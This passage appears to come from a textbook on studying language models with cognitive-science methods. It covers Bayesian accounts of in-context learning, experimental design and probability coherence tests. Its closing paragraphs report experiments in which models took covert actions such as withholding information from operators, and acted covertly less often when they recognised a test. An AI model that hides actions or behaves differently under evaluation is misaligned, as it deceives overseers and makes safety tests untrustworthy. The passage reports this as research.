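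To compare a trained network h with the two predictors, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance d between their outputs and calculated

relative distance = ½ × [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)].

The result is 0 for a network that predicts exactly like G and 1 for one that predicts exactly like M. In all three settings, the predictions of networks trained for a fixed time shifted from M's towards G's as the number of tasks grew. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks' predictions started close to G's and shifted towards M's during training.

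### Deriving the weight on memorising

The theory treats a network's prediction as a weighted average:

prediction = σ(η) × M + (1 − σ(η)) × G, where σ(η) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)).

The function σ turns any number η into a weight between 0 and 1. The number itself is the logarithm of the posterior odds of M against G after training, which Bayes' rule splits into evidence and prior:

η = log [P(training data | M) / P(training data | G)] + log [P(M) / P(G)].

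The analysis therefore uses Bayes' rule twice, once to infer the task from a sequence and once to weigh the two predictors over the course of training.

The evidence part comes from the training loss. The loss is a negative log probability, so each training sequence favours M by an average of ΔL = L_G − L_M, the difference between the two predictors' losses. A learner that made full use of N sequences would accumulate N × ΔL of evidence for M.

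Neural networks make poorer use of their data, and this is where the power law enters. Their loss typically falls with training as

L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A / N^α,

where L(∞) is the level it approaches, A is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly progress slows. Adding up A / n^α over N steps gives a total that grows as N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues use this total to define an effective amount of data, γN^(1−α), and put it in place of N.

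The prior expresses a simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. The prior probability of a predictor Q is proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β), where K(Q) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces its outputs. The exponent β accounts for the difference between writing a predictor as a program and implementing it in a transformer. A program for M has to contain a table of all the training tasks, so it gets longer as D grows, while a program for G stays the same length.

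Putting the two parts together gives

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β,

where the complexity term ΔK^β is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

| Symbol | Meaning | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N | Training steps so far | Set by the experimenter |
| D | Number of different tasks in training | Set by the experimenter |
| ΔL | How much lower M's average loss is than G's on training sequences | Calculated from the two predictors; changes with D |
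| K_M, K_G | Program lengths of the two predictors | Estimated by compressing code and data; K_M grows with D |
| α | How quickly learning slows | Fitted |
| β | How heavily complexity counts | Fitted |
| γ | Scale of the evidence | Fitted |

The power law and the simplicity bias are the "limits on computation" in Anderson's scheme. Without them, the analysis would predict that the model memorises almost from the start.

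Some steps of the derivation are loose. γ depends by definition on a predictor's loss, which differs between M and G and changes with D, but the model treats γ as a constant. The weight also depends only on training, whereas strict Bayesian averaging would shift it further as the network read each new sequence, because the sequence is evidence for one predictor or the other. The formula is therefore a well-motivated approximation, and the main evidence for it has to be how well it predicts.

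### A worked example

With invented values of α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and a complexity term of 10, η = 0.1 × √N − 10. This is zero when √N is 100, so the model switches from generalising to memorising at N = 10,000 steps.

| Training steps | Weight on memorising, complexity term 10 | Same, complexity term 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| 6,400 | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | under 0.001 |
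| 14,400 | 0.88 | under 0.001 |
| 22,500 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 40,000 | over 0.999 | 0.50 |

In the two-urn example, where G gave red a probability of 0.667 and M gave 0.722, a network with these values would predict 0.673 after 6,400 steps and 0.715 after 14,400.

Doubling the complexity term delays the switch from 10,000 steps to 40,000, because evidence grows with the square root of training time. Halving ΔL has the same effect. If evidence grew in proportion to training time (α = 0), the switch would come after 100 steps, and doubling the complexity term would delay it to 200.

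The example also shows why networks generalise first. Early in training there is little evidence, so the prior dominates, and it favours the shorter program. M fits the training data better, and this advantage grows with training until it outweighs the complexity term. With a very large number of tasks, that can take longer than any training run.

### How well the model fits

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the length of the sequences, the number of dimensions (or ball types) and the width of the network. For each combination, they used 11 training runs to map behaviour across training steps and numbers of tasks, producing 72 maps in all. For each map, they fitted α, β and γ to the network's outputs on 80% of the conditions and held out the other 20%.

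The model's predictions matched the networks' closely. On average, R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.97 in linear regression, agreement was 0.92 in classification, and rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns. Removing any of the three parameters worsened the fit. Without α, for example, the model predicted memorisation much too early.

These scores make the theory look somewhat better than it is, because any weighting of M and G will fit where the two make nearly the same prediction. Checking the weight itself is a harder test, and the results there are also strong. The model's weight on M correlated with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or 0.99 in each setting, although the fitting procedure never used those distances. An earlier approach by Park and colleagues fitted a separate weight for every combination of training time and number of tasks, which would take over 900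 parameters for many of these maps and could not predict a combination it had not been fitted to.

### Predictions beyond the fit

Wurgaft and colleagues also used balls and urns to test several predictions that the formula had not been fitted to. If the theory is right, the relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and it did. Behaviour should also change abruptly near the point where η is zero. They found the sharpest change there, but they calculated sharpness from S-shaped curves already fitted to the data. Such curves always bend most sharply on either side of their midpoint, so this tested only where the change occurs.

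The most informative prediction concerns the time of the switch, N*. Setting η to zero gives

N* = [ΔK^β / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks makes the complexity term larger. It also makes ΔL smaller, because a long list of stored tasks covers the possibilities almost as densely as the whole distribution does. The exponent magnifies both changes. In the invented example, doubling the complexity term and halving ΔL together would delay the switch sixteenfold, to 160,000 steps. The switching time should therefore grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and if ΔL becomes small enough, the switch may never happen.

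Testing this took training runs of 100,000 steps for up to 128 tasks, 2 million for 256 and 10 million for 512. The observed switching times did grow faster than linearly and mostly followed the predicted curve. The last two points departed from it because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. This pattern was found in the fitted values, not predicted in advance, but it suggests that larger networks penalise complexity less. It is also consistent with experiments on OLMo models, in which only the larger models learned rare tasks.

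### Where the model needs help

The theory includes only two predictors. At the start of training a network resembles neither, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only after a minimum amount of training, which they set by a rule of thumb. Other artificial settings have more candidate predictors. Park and colleagues identified four in a task built on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that extending the theory to more predictors would be straightforward, but they have not done so.

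Their measure of complexity is also rough. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so they wrote each predictor as a Python program, added any data it needed, ran four compression programs on the result and took the smallest file. This measure ignores how easy each operation is for a transformer. It failed in three classification conditions, where the two programs compressed to about the same size but the networks were strongly biased towards memorising when there were few items to store. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of G's program by five in those conditions to make the model fit. They report this openly, but it is the kind of after-the-fact adjustment that critics of rational analysis complain about.

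Training with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) produced another mismatch. Under the theory, a network should eventually behave exactly like M whenever M has the lower loss, but many networks stopped partway. Reducing the learning rate during training brought some of them closer to the predicted path, but in linear regression this worked with a warm-up of 500 steps and failed with one of 5,000.

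The fitted model covers only sequences from tasks in the training set. Its predictions for new tasks, where M and G differ most, have not yet been tested. The tasks are also far simpler than language, although *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends a similar Bayesian account to large language models and to activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a network's activations.

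### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

The idea that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference is older than this model. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) note that a document usually keeps to one subject or style, so a model has to infer this hidden "concept" from the earlier words to predict the later ones well. Given a prompt with several examples, the model can use the same ability to infer what they have in common. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset in which each document had a hidden concept, and the networks they trained on it learned from examples in the prompt.

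Raventós and colleagues called their networks "non-Bayesian" only in the sense that Bayesian inference with the training problems as its prior cannot fully explain what the networks do. When there were many training problems, the networks' outputs departed from the predictions of such inference. The researchers acknowledge that ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, whose prior is the whole distribution of problems.

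Raventós and colleagues also found a threshold in the number of problems above which further training brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues present their results as a refutation. They report that above the threshold their networks did get closer to G but approached M faster, so the networks might still end up memorising. However, the examples they name had 256 and 512 problems, while Raventós and colleagues put the threshold at about 2,900 for small networks and between 16,384 and 32,768 for larger ones. The two experiments used different noise levels and sequence lengths, so their thresholds need not agree, but the refutation is weaker than Wurgaft and colleagues suggest.

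Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested commercial and open models directly. Their test relies on the martingale property: a Bayesian predictor cannot learn anything from data it made up itself. Imagine a drug trial in which 7 of 10 patients have recovered, and a model that uses the add-one rule. It gives the next patient a probability of 8/12, or 0.667, of recovering. Now let the model invent one more patient before it predicts. If the invented patient recovers, the prediction rises to 9/13, and if not, it falls to 8/13. Weighted by how often the model invents each outcome, the average is

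0.667 × 0.692 + 0.333 × 0.615 = 0.667,

which is where it started. A model that reacted more strongly to its own inventions, with predictions of 0.75 and 0.60 in the two cases, would average 0.70. It would have become more optimistic without seeing a single new patient.

Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using three simple artificial datasets. The property held in the models' short continuations, but the predictions drifted in longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

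Their argument depends on the data being exchangeable, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. This is true of a list of trial patients but not of ordinary text, which these models were trained on. A Bayesian predictor that had learned from text could reasonably treat a long run of similar outcomes as a trend. Xie and colleagues found that their networks were sensitive to the order of examples, and listed this as one way their small experiment resembled real language models. The drift therefore rules out a Bayesian model in which the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, but some other Bayesian model might still fit. The drift is still a practical problem for anyone using a language model to fill in missing patients.

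Wurgaft and colleagues reply that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They cautiously conclude that it is approximately Bayesian in their networks, given a simplicity bias and inefficient use of data. Their question is better, but it makes "Bayesian" a much less informative description unless researchers fix the assumptions before looking at the behaviour.

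### Finding out which prior a network uses

Even if a network's predictions closely match a Bayesian predictor's, the two may not share a prior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that different priors and posteriors can lead to identical predictions. For example, someone who is sure that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, and so does someone who is sure that the coin has either two heads or two tails but has no idea which.

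One can tell these two people apart by asking each to imagine a hundred tosses, several times. The first will imagine about 50 heads every time, and the second will imagine all heads or all tails. Aswadi and colleagues do the same with a trained network. They let it generate a long sequence from an empty prompt, calculate the task implied by the sequence (such as the proportion of heads), and repeat this many times. The distribution of the results estimates the network's prior. Repeating the procedure with some data in the prompt estimates its posterior.

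They first tested the method on a network trained on coins whose bias was equally likely to take any value. Given 32 tosses with 5 heads, the network's recovered prior and posterior closely matched the Bayesian ones. They then applied the method to balls and urns, linear regression and Markov chains. In all three, the recovered posteriors moved from the memorising to the generalising form as the number of tasks grew, and at intermediate numbers the networks generalised first and memorised later. For balls and urns with prompts of 16 draws, the posteriors showed the effect of the number of tasks, but a comparison of predictions did not.

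The findings about memorising and generalising therefore hold up under a more demanding measurement, with one exception. When a network trained on eight regression problems received data from a new problem, its recovered posterior matched neither ideal predictor. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network departed from both or their method had failed. The method is valid only if the order of the generated data eventually stops mattering, which is hard to verify even in small networks. Falck and colleagues found that large language models drift when they generate long sequences, which is good reason to doubt that the method would work on them without changes.

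### Predictions with nothing fitted

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) leave themselves no freedom to choose assumptions after seeing the results. They compare the network with "informed Bayes", the ideal predictor given the family of sources that generated the training sequences and how often each source occurs. This predictor has no parameters to fit to the network. They calculate its predictions first, then test the network under conditions that were absent from its training.

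In one family, each symbol stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own independent Markov chain. A network that learns this needs to estimate two small tables of probabilities instead of one very large one. Feder and Urbanke then scrambled the symbols so that the network's way of splitting them into pairs no longer worked. They calculated that, however long the sequence became, informed Bayes would still have an extra loss of 2.237 bits per symbol compared with a predictor that knew the true source. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.309 bits for the network and 2.299 bits for informed Bayes on the same sequences.

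In another test they replaced one or both tables partway through a sequence. Informed Bayes predicts that replacing both would raise the loss by twice as much as replacing one. The predicted increase for two tables was 0.345 bits, and the measured increase was 0.350. As they note, any predictor that handles the two chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the result shows that the network had learned to separate the chains but provides little evidence about whether it follows Bayes' rule.

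In a third family, one setting controls how much the next symbol depends on the current one, which makes it clearer when a network uses a regularity. When there is no dependence, looking up what followed a symbol earlier in the sequence made the predictions of both informed Bayes and the network slightly worse. At a stronger setting, after 64 symbols, the lookup improved informed Bayes's predictions by 0.262 bits and the network's by 0.263.

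The networks needed enough capacity and training to achieve these matches. In a harder version of the paired-symbols task, the pairing was hidden and changed with every sequence. Two-layer networks did no better than a predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training came close to informed Bayes, with an extra loss of about 0.040 bits compared with 0.038 for informed Bayes. Knowing the optimum was therefore not enough to predict what a small network would do.

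Feder and Urbanke's networks had at most 26 million parameters and saw at most 64 different symbols. Every training sequence came from a newly drawn source, so the networks had no fixed set of tasks to memorise, and the results are not evidence about the switch that Wurgaft and colleagues studied. Feder and Urbanke also warn that matching the losses of informed Bayes does not show that a network computes a posterior. The same comparison cannot be made for language models, because nobody can write down the family of sources that produced internet text.

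## Running controlled behavioural experiments

Investigators can run an experiment without a formula for ideal behaviour, but they need at least two explanations that predict different results, and a factor they can change in the model's input or training data.

### From rival explanations to test items

Suppose a language model often errs when it judges whether arguments are logically valid. It might be going by whether the conclusion is believable, or it might be answering "valid" every time. Either habit gives 50% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, where half of each kind have believable conclusions. Researchers can distinguish the two habits by comparing how often the model answers "valid" when the conclusion is believable and when it is not.

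| Explanation | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the logic | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Goes by believability | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "valid" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of design. In one example, the premises are "all students read" and "some people who read also write essays", and the conclusion is "some students write essays". This argument is invalid. Replacing the essay writers with professors keeps it invalid but makes the conclusion hard to believe, and people accept the argument much less often.

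A pair like this is meant to differ in only one respect, but changing a word also changes its length and how often it appears in text, and word frequency alone can change a model's accuracy. Experimenters therefore need many pairs so that these differences average out. Lampinen and colleagues also wrote versions with nonsense words, about which a model should have no strong beliefs. When an experiment tests the effect of adding text, the control should contain added text too. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* describes experiments on whether explanations help a model learn from examples in its prompt. One control used true statements that explained nothing, and another used the same explanations attached to the wrong problems.

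Experimenters also need to control the order of the options. Suppose a model can't tell which of two options is right and picks the first 70% of the time. It scores 70% if the right answer always comes first and 30% if it always comes second. Putting the right answer first in half the trials brings the score to 50%, which is chance level. Labels such as "A" and "B" need swapping for the same reason.

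Experimenters should also ask each question in several wordings, because an effect that appears with only one wording may come from that wording. They should ask it more than once, because a model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, and so can give different answers to the same prompt.

### Why 1,000 answers to 10 items are not 1,000 observations

Researchers can easily ask a language model the same question many times, which makes it easy to overestimate how much data they have. Suppose an experimenter asks a model 10 questions 100 times each and gets 600 correct answers. If all 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value) would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points.

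But suppose the model gets five of the questions right 90% of the time and the other five 30% of the time. Another set of 10 questions might well include seven hard ones, and accuracy would then be 48%. If the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about questions of this kind in general, the standard error is about 10 points. The effective number of observations is

total answers / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

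where m is the number of answers per item and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between items. Here m is 100 and ρ is 0.375, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 26. Asking each question another 100 times would hardly help, while 1,000 different questions asked once each would bring the standard error down to about 1.5 points.

A mixed-effects model builds this into the analysis. For right or wrong answers, a simple version is

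log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × condition + item effect + wording effect.

The fixed effect b₁ is the difference the experiment is meant to measure. The item and wording effects are "random", meaning that the analysis treats them as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread. If the effect of the condition may differ between items, the analysis should let b₁ vary across them too. This can change the conclusion. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' tasks, two of the five language models did better on realistic problems, but the advantage was only marginally significant once the analysis allowed for differences between items.

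Testing one trained copy of a model also gives a sample of one. Ananthaswamy's *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan by Princeton researchers to test perhaps 30 copies of the same model, each trained from a different random start. If accuracy varied between 50% and 90% across copies, a ten-point difference between single copies of two models would mean little. Nobody outside the companies that train commercial systems can do this with them, so findings about GPT-4 are based on a single training run.

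### Beliefs in logical reasoning

Lampinen and colleagues gave three tasks to nearly 1,000 people and to five models from 2022 and 2023: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. In the easiest task, people and models chose one of two endings for a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." Both groups were mostly right, and the sentence's content had no significant effect on accuracy.

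On the validity task, people and all five models were more accurate when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. People and three of the models erred mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and less often by rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable ones. The other two models showed no such asymmetry.

The third task was Wason's selection task, which dates from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, people have to turn over D and 7, but most choose D and 3. They do much better with a familiar rule, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. In the new experiment, realistic rules again helped people and clearly helped three of the models. However, most people performed near chance even on realistic rules, and only the slowest 15%, who took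 over 80 seconds, did better.

People and models differed more in their errors than in their accuracy. People tended to pick the two cards named in the rule. Models did this less often, but more often picked a card to which the rule does not apply, such as F. Some of these differences depended on how the experimenters scored the models' answers, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the content effect, which remained when the scoring and instructions changed.

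Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect. Models may copy the mistakes of the people who wrote their training text, or they may learn independently that the next statement in a text is usually a believable one. Changing the prompt can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same answers. That would require training models on text without these human errors.

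### Probability judgments that do not add up

Probability theory makes it possible to test a model's judgments without knowing the right answers. The probabilities of an event and its opposite have to add up to 1, so Ku and colleagues suggest checking whether

P(A) + P(not A) − 1

equals zero. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.40 and no rain 0.70 (invented answers), the result is 0.10, and at least one answer must be wrong.

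Passing this check shows less than one might think. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes perfectly. So does one that pulls every judgment towards 0.5, as the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment, supposes that people do. In this theory a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event occurs, and combines the count with a prior of strength β. The average judgment of an event with underlying probability θ is then

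(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, some invented underlying probabilities change as follows.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| not A | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| B but not A | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The judgments of A and not A still add up to 1. But P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B), which should be 0, comes to 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. The distortion adds β / (N + 2β) to every judgment, and because this expression has two positive terms and one negative, one of those added amounts is left over.

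Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on eight identities, which are combinations of probabilities that should equal zero. They used 24 pairs of events about English weather and world politics. As in people, identities with equal numbers of positive and negative terms came out near zero, and the deviations grew as the numbers became more unequal. Larger models deviated less. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question five times, the answers varied most for events judged about 50% likely. People show the same pattern, and the Bayesian Sampler predicts it.

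A rival theory, in which people follow probability theory but misread some of the imagined cases, predicts much the same pattern. Zhu and Griffiths concede that their data do not distinguish it from the Bayesian Sampler. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because an argument links next-word prediction to Bayesian inference, but that argument relies on the assumption that the order of observations doesn't matter, which is doubtful for text.

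*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports that current models pass the simple checks almost everywhere. It therefore tests a harder identity, in which the model has to infer a hidden fact. For instance, the model might see a news source's record and judge whether the source is careful and whether its latest report is true. Suppose the model gives a 0.6 probability that the source is careful, and says the report is 0.9 likely to be true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is not. The probability that the report is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the model answers 0.80 when asked directly, its judgments conflict. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

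GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by under 2 percentage points on average. Five other models did worse, and the gap was largest for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to test whether such gaps were stable. Gaps of +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 would average zero and indicate unstable answers, while gaps of +0.3, +0.4 and +0.2 would indicate a real inconsistency. To estimate the stable part, he squared each question's average gap, took the mean over questions, subtracted a third of the variance due to wording, and took the square root.

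On a log-odds scale, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap (0.26), but the stable part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Asking several times and averaging the answers should therefore help GLM more. These estimates are rough, since they rest on 83 cases and their 95% intervals overlap. The models also erred in different directions on questions about whether several claims were all true. Haiku's direct answers tended to be too high relative to its other judgments, as people's often are, while Gemini's were too low, so the human pattern doesn't hold for language models in general.

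### Visual search and mixed-up features

The visual search experiments mentioned in connection with Marr's levels show how to rule out an obvious rival explanation. A model that fails to find an object in a crowded picture might be unable to cope with many objects. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on pictures with 4 to 50 distractors. All four found a green circle among red circles every time, however many red circles there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The number of objects can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same in both conditions.

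Campbell and colleagues used the explanation given earlier, that objects with shared features interfere with one another, to predict that models should count better when the objects vary more. The results matched this unusual prediction. Accuracy was highest when every object had its own colour and shape and lowest when all the objects were identical.

In a third task, the models described scenes. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form such a set, and a system that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Models made the most errors on scenes with the most triplets. But the researchers changed the number of triplets by varying how many colours and shapes appeared, so this result alone can't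 show whether the errors came from the triplets or from the lack of variety.

Later studies support the interference account. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) also found that GPT-4o got worse with more distractors when it had to combine features, but the gap between the easy and hard searches varied between models. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examined the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. The interference account requires objects to share codes for colour and shape, and the similarities between these activations matched such a scheme (a correlation of 0.93) better than one with a separate code for each combination (0.63).

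### Predicting where reasoning hurts

Step-by-step reasoning usually improves a model's answers. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) looked for exceptions using six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words.

| Task | Why thinking harms people | Effect of reasoning on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether letter strings fit a hidden grammar | The pattern is hard to put into words | Accuracy fell in most models |
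| Recognising a face | A verbal description interferes with visual memory | Accuracy fell in all six models tested |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Explaining favours broad rules | Learning took up to 331% more rounds |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Explaining how both statements could be true hides the conflict | Generally helped |
| Judging how far a glass can tilt | Imagining the movement works better than words | Little difference |
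| Choosing between options with many features | Memory overload | Helped |

In the grammar task, a model was given 15 strings from an artificial grammar and judged whether a new string belonged to it. The task had 4,400 problems from 100 grammars, and the wrong strings differed from correct ones by a single letter. Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%. The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, is between GPT-4o without reasoning and o1-preview, which are different models, so reasoning may not account for all of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher with reasoning (67.7%, against 65.9%). The smallest models were already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to drop.

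Liu and colleagues argue that the human result carries over when it comes from language or generalising, which models share with people, but not when it comes from an ability models lack or a limitation they don't have. For example, models have seen a great deal of formal logic, can keep a long list of features in view, and have no sense of movement for words to disrupt. These explanations are sensible but hard to test with only one study for each kind of task. Anyone applying the rule to a new task would have to decide beforehand which differences between people and models matter.

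Later work has found more cases where reasoning changes or harms performance. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar result, predicting that reasoning should also weaken the associations measured by implicit bias tests if they are learned in a similar way. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean but hurt performance on some questions about everyday physics. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with more errors on questions about other people's beliefs. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the errors, which is better evidence of harm than the correlation, since hard questions could lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

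### Changing the training data

Input experiments show what a finished model responds to. To find out why it came to respond that way, researchers train new models on altered data. Chan and colleagues did this in 2022 for in-context learning. Earlier researchers had produced this ability deliberately by giving a network several examples of each category at once and reassigning the labels for every new task. Ordinary text isn't arranged this way, so it was unclear why language models learn in context.

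According to *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, Chan and colleagues suspected two properties of language. One is skew. In most languages a word's frequency is roughly proportional to

1 / rank^a, with a close to 1,

so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the commonest. The other is burstiness, the tendency of a word that has appeared once in a document to appear there again. Chan and colleagues trained networks from scratch on artificial data in which they could vary both, and found that the two together were enough to produce in-context learning of new categories. Skewed data contain too many rare items to memorise easily, and burstiness means that earlier examples in the same sequence are useful. The best balance between remembering common items and learning new ones came at an exponent of about 1, close to that of natural language. Because in-context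 learning can disappear with further training, the result also depends on when one tests the network.

Prystawski and colleagues (2023) used the same approach to explain why reasoning in steps helps. They trained small transformers on sets of related variables in which only closely connected variables appeared together. The networks estimated the relation between distant variables better if they first generated the ones in between. The benefit depended on this local structure in the training data. Similarly, a person who has never seen A and C together can relate them through B if they know that A affects B and that B affects C.

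In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, Prystawski and Goodman extended this to people under time pressure. Their 162 participants learned how neighbouring lights in a row of five were connected, then predicted lights further along. Half had only five seconds per prediction. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that time pressure would reduce accuracy most for distant lights, because people would stop reasoning in steps. Instead, accuracy fell slightly more for neighbouring lights.

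They concluded that people still went through the steps but made more mistakes at each. If each step goes wrong with probability p, two mistakes cancel out, because every light is either on or off. The chance of a correct answer after n steps is therefore

½ × [1 + (1 − 2p)^n].

With p = 0.1, this gives 0.90 for one step and 0.76 for three. With p = 0.3, it gives 0.70 and 0.53. Time pressure therefore lowers accuracy about as much for neighbouring lights as for distant ones, where accuracy is already close to guessing. Prystawski and Goodman reproduced the pattern with small transformers by taking each step's prediction from an earlier layer, so that each step used less computation. Because they had preregistered their prediction, readers can tell that this account came after the data and needs a new test.

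Misra and Mahowald (2024) instead removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text. These phrases are rare and break the usual rule that "a" goes with a singular noun. Models trained without a single example still scored such phrases higher than scrambled versions, but the gap shrank when the researchers also removed related phrases such as "a few days". The models had therefore generalised from more common constructions, which no test of a finished commercial model could have shown. All of these experiments used models far smaller than current commercial systems, so they show that a kind of data can have an effect, but not whether it did in any particular product.

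### Confounds and how to check for them

A model may have seen a test before and could give the right answer from memory. Wason's card problem, for example, appears in many textbooks and web pages. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems with the same logical structure, and Potash replaced the names in real claims with invented ones. Comparing a model's results on old and new items gives an estimate of how much memory contributes, provided the new items are equally hard. Testing people on both is one way to check whether they are. Nonsense words are less reliable for this purpose because they can change the task. In the card problem, Lampinen and colleagues had to write rules about having "more bem" and "less stope", which call for a different kind of inference.

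Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Ku and colleagues warn that a model's failure may come from the phrasing or the scoring. Researchers can check for this by removing obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. With a few examples in the prompt, Chinchilla went from strong content bias to nearly perfect accuracy on the sentence-completion task, so it already had the ability. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports that adding visual structure to the picture raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on one set of search problems from 0.80 to 0.86. Success can also be misleading. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that models often started from the answer options and looked for reasons to justify one. Making them work out an answer before matching it to the options counters this.

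A low score can reflect weakness in either or both of two abilities. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, built a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players try buttons for several rounds, then name the biased one. To separate gathering evidence from using it, the researchers calculated how well each player would have done by making the best final choice from the evidence it had collected. Suppose a player wins 50% of games, would have won 60% with ideal final choices, and could have won 68% with ideal play throughout. The player lost 10 points by using evidence poorly and 8 by gathering it poorly. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from using evidence poorly by 10.9 points on average, but their losses from gathering it poorly by only 3.0. Models also sometimes pressed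 unavailable buttons, which the human version did not allow, so the researchers repeated the comparison without those games and got a similar result.

Swapping the order of options does not deal with every bias towards particular answers. A model may favour the word "valid" simply because that word is more common, and under plain scoring several of Lampinen and colleagues' models called every argument valid. Their remedy was to compare how much the question raised the probability of each answer:

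score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt).

Suppose the question gives "valid" a probability of 0.6 and "invalid" 0.2, while a neutral prompt gives them 0.5 and 0.05. Dividing each probability by its neutral value gives 1.2 for "valid" and 4 for "invalid", so the corrected answer is "invalid". The correction can also remove the effect under study, so Lampinen and colleagues left it out of the sentence-completion task, where they wanted to measure the preference for believable sentences. A careful experimenter reports both the raw and corrected scores, which requires access to the model's probabilities.

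A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported experiments on covert actions, such as withholding information from an operator. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like an evaluation. The researchers altered the reasoning to add or remove such remarks, and found that the models acted covertly less often when they took the situation for a test.

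If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, a reassuring result about its honesty or obedience could be worthless. Recognition probably matters less for a task like finding a green L, but a model that recognises a famous psychology puzzle might give the textbook answer instead of the one it would otherwise give. The experimenter can present the same problem both as an obvious test and as part of ordinary work, and compare the answers. Searching the model's reasoning for mentions of a test also helps, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so finding no mention is weak evidence that it didn't.

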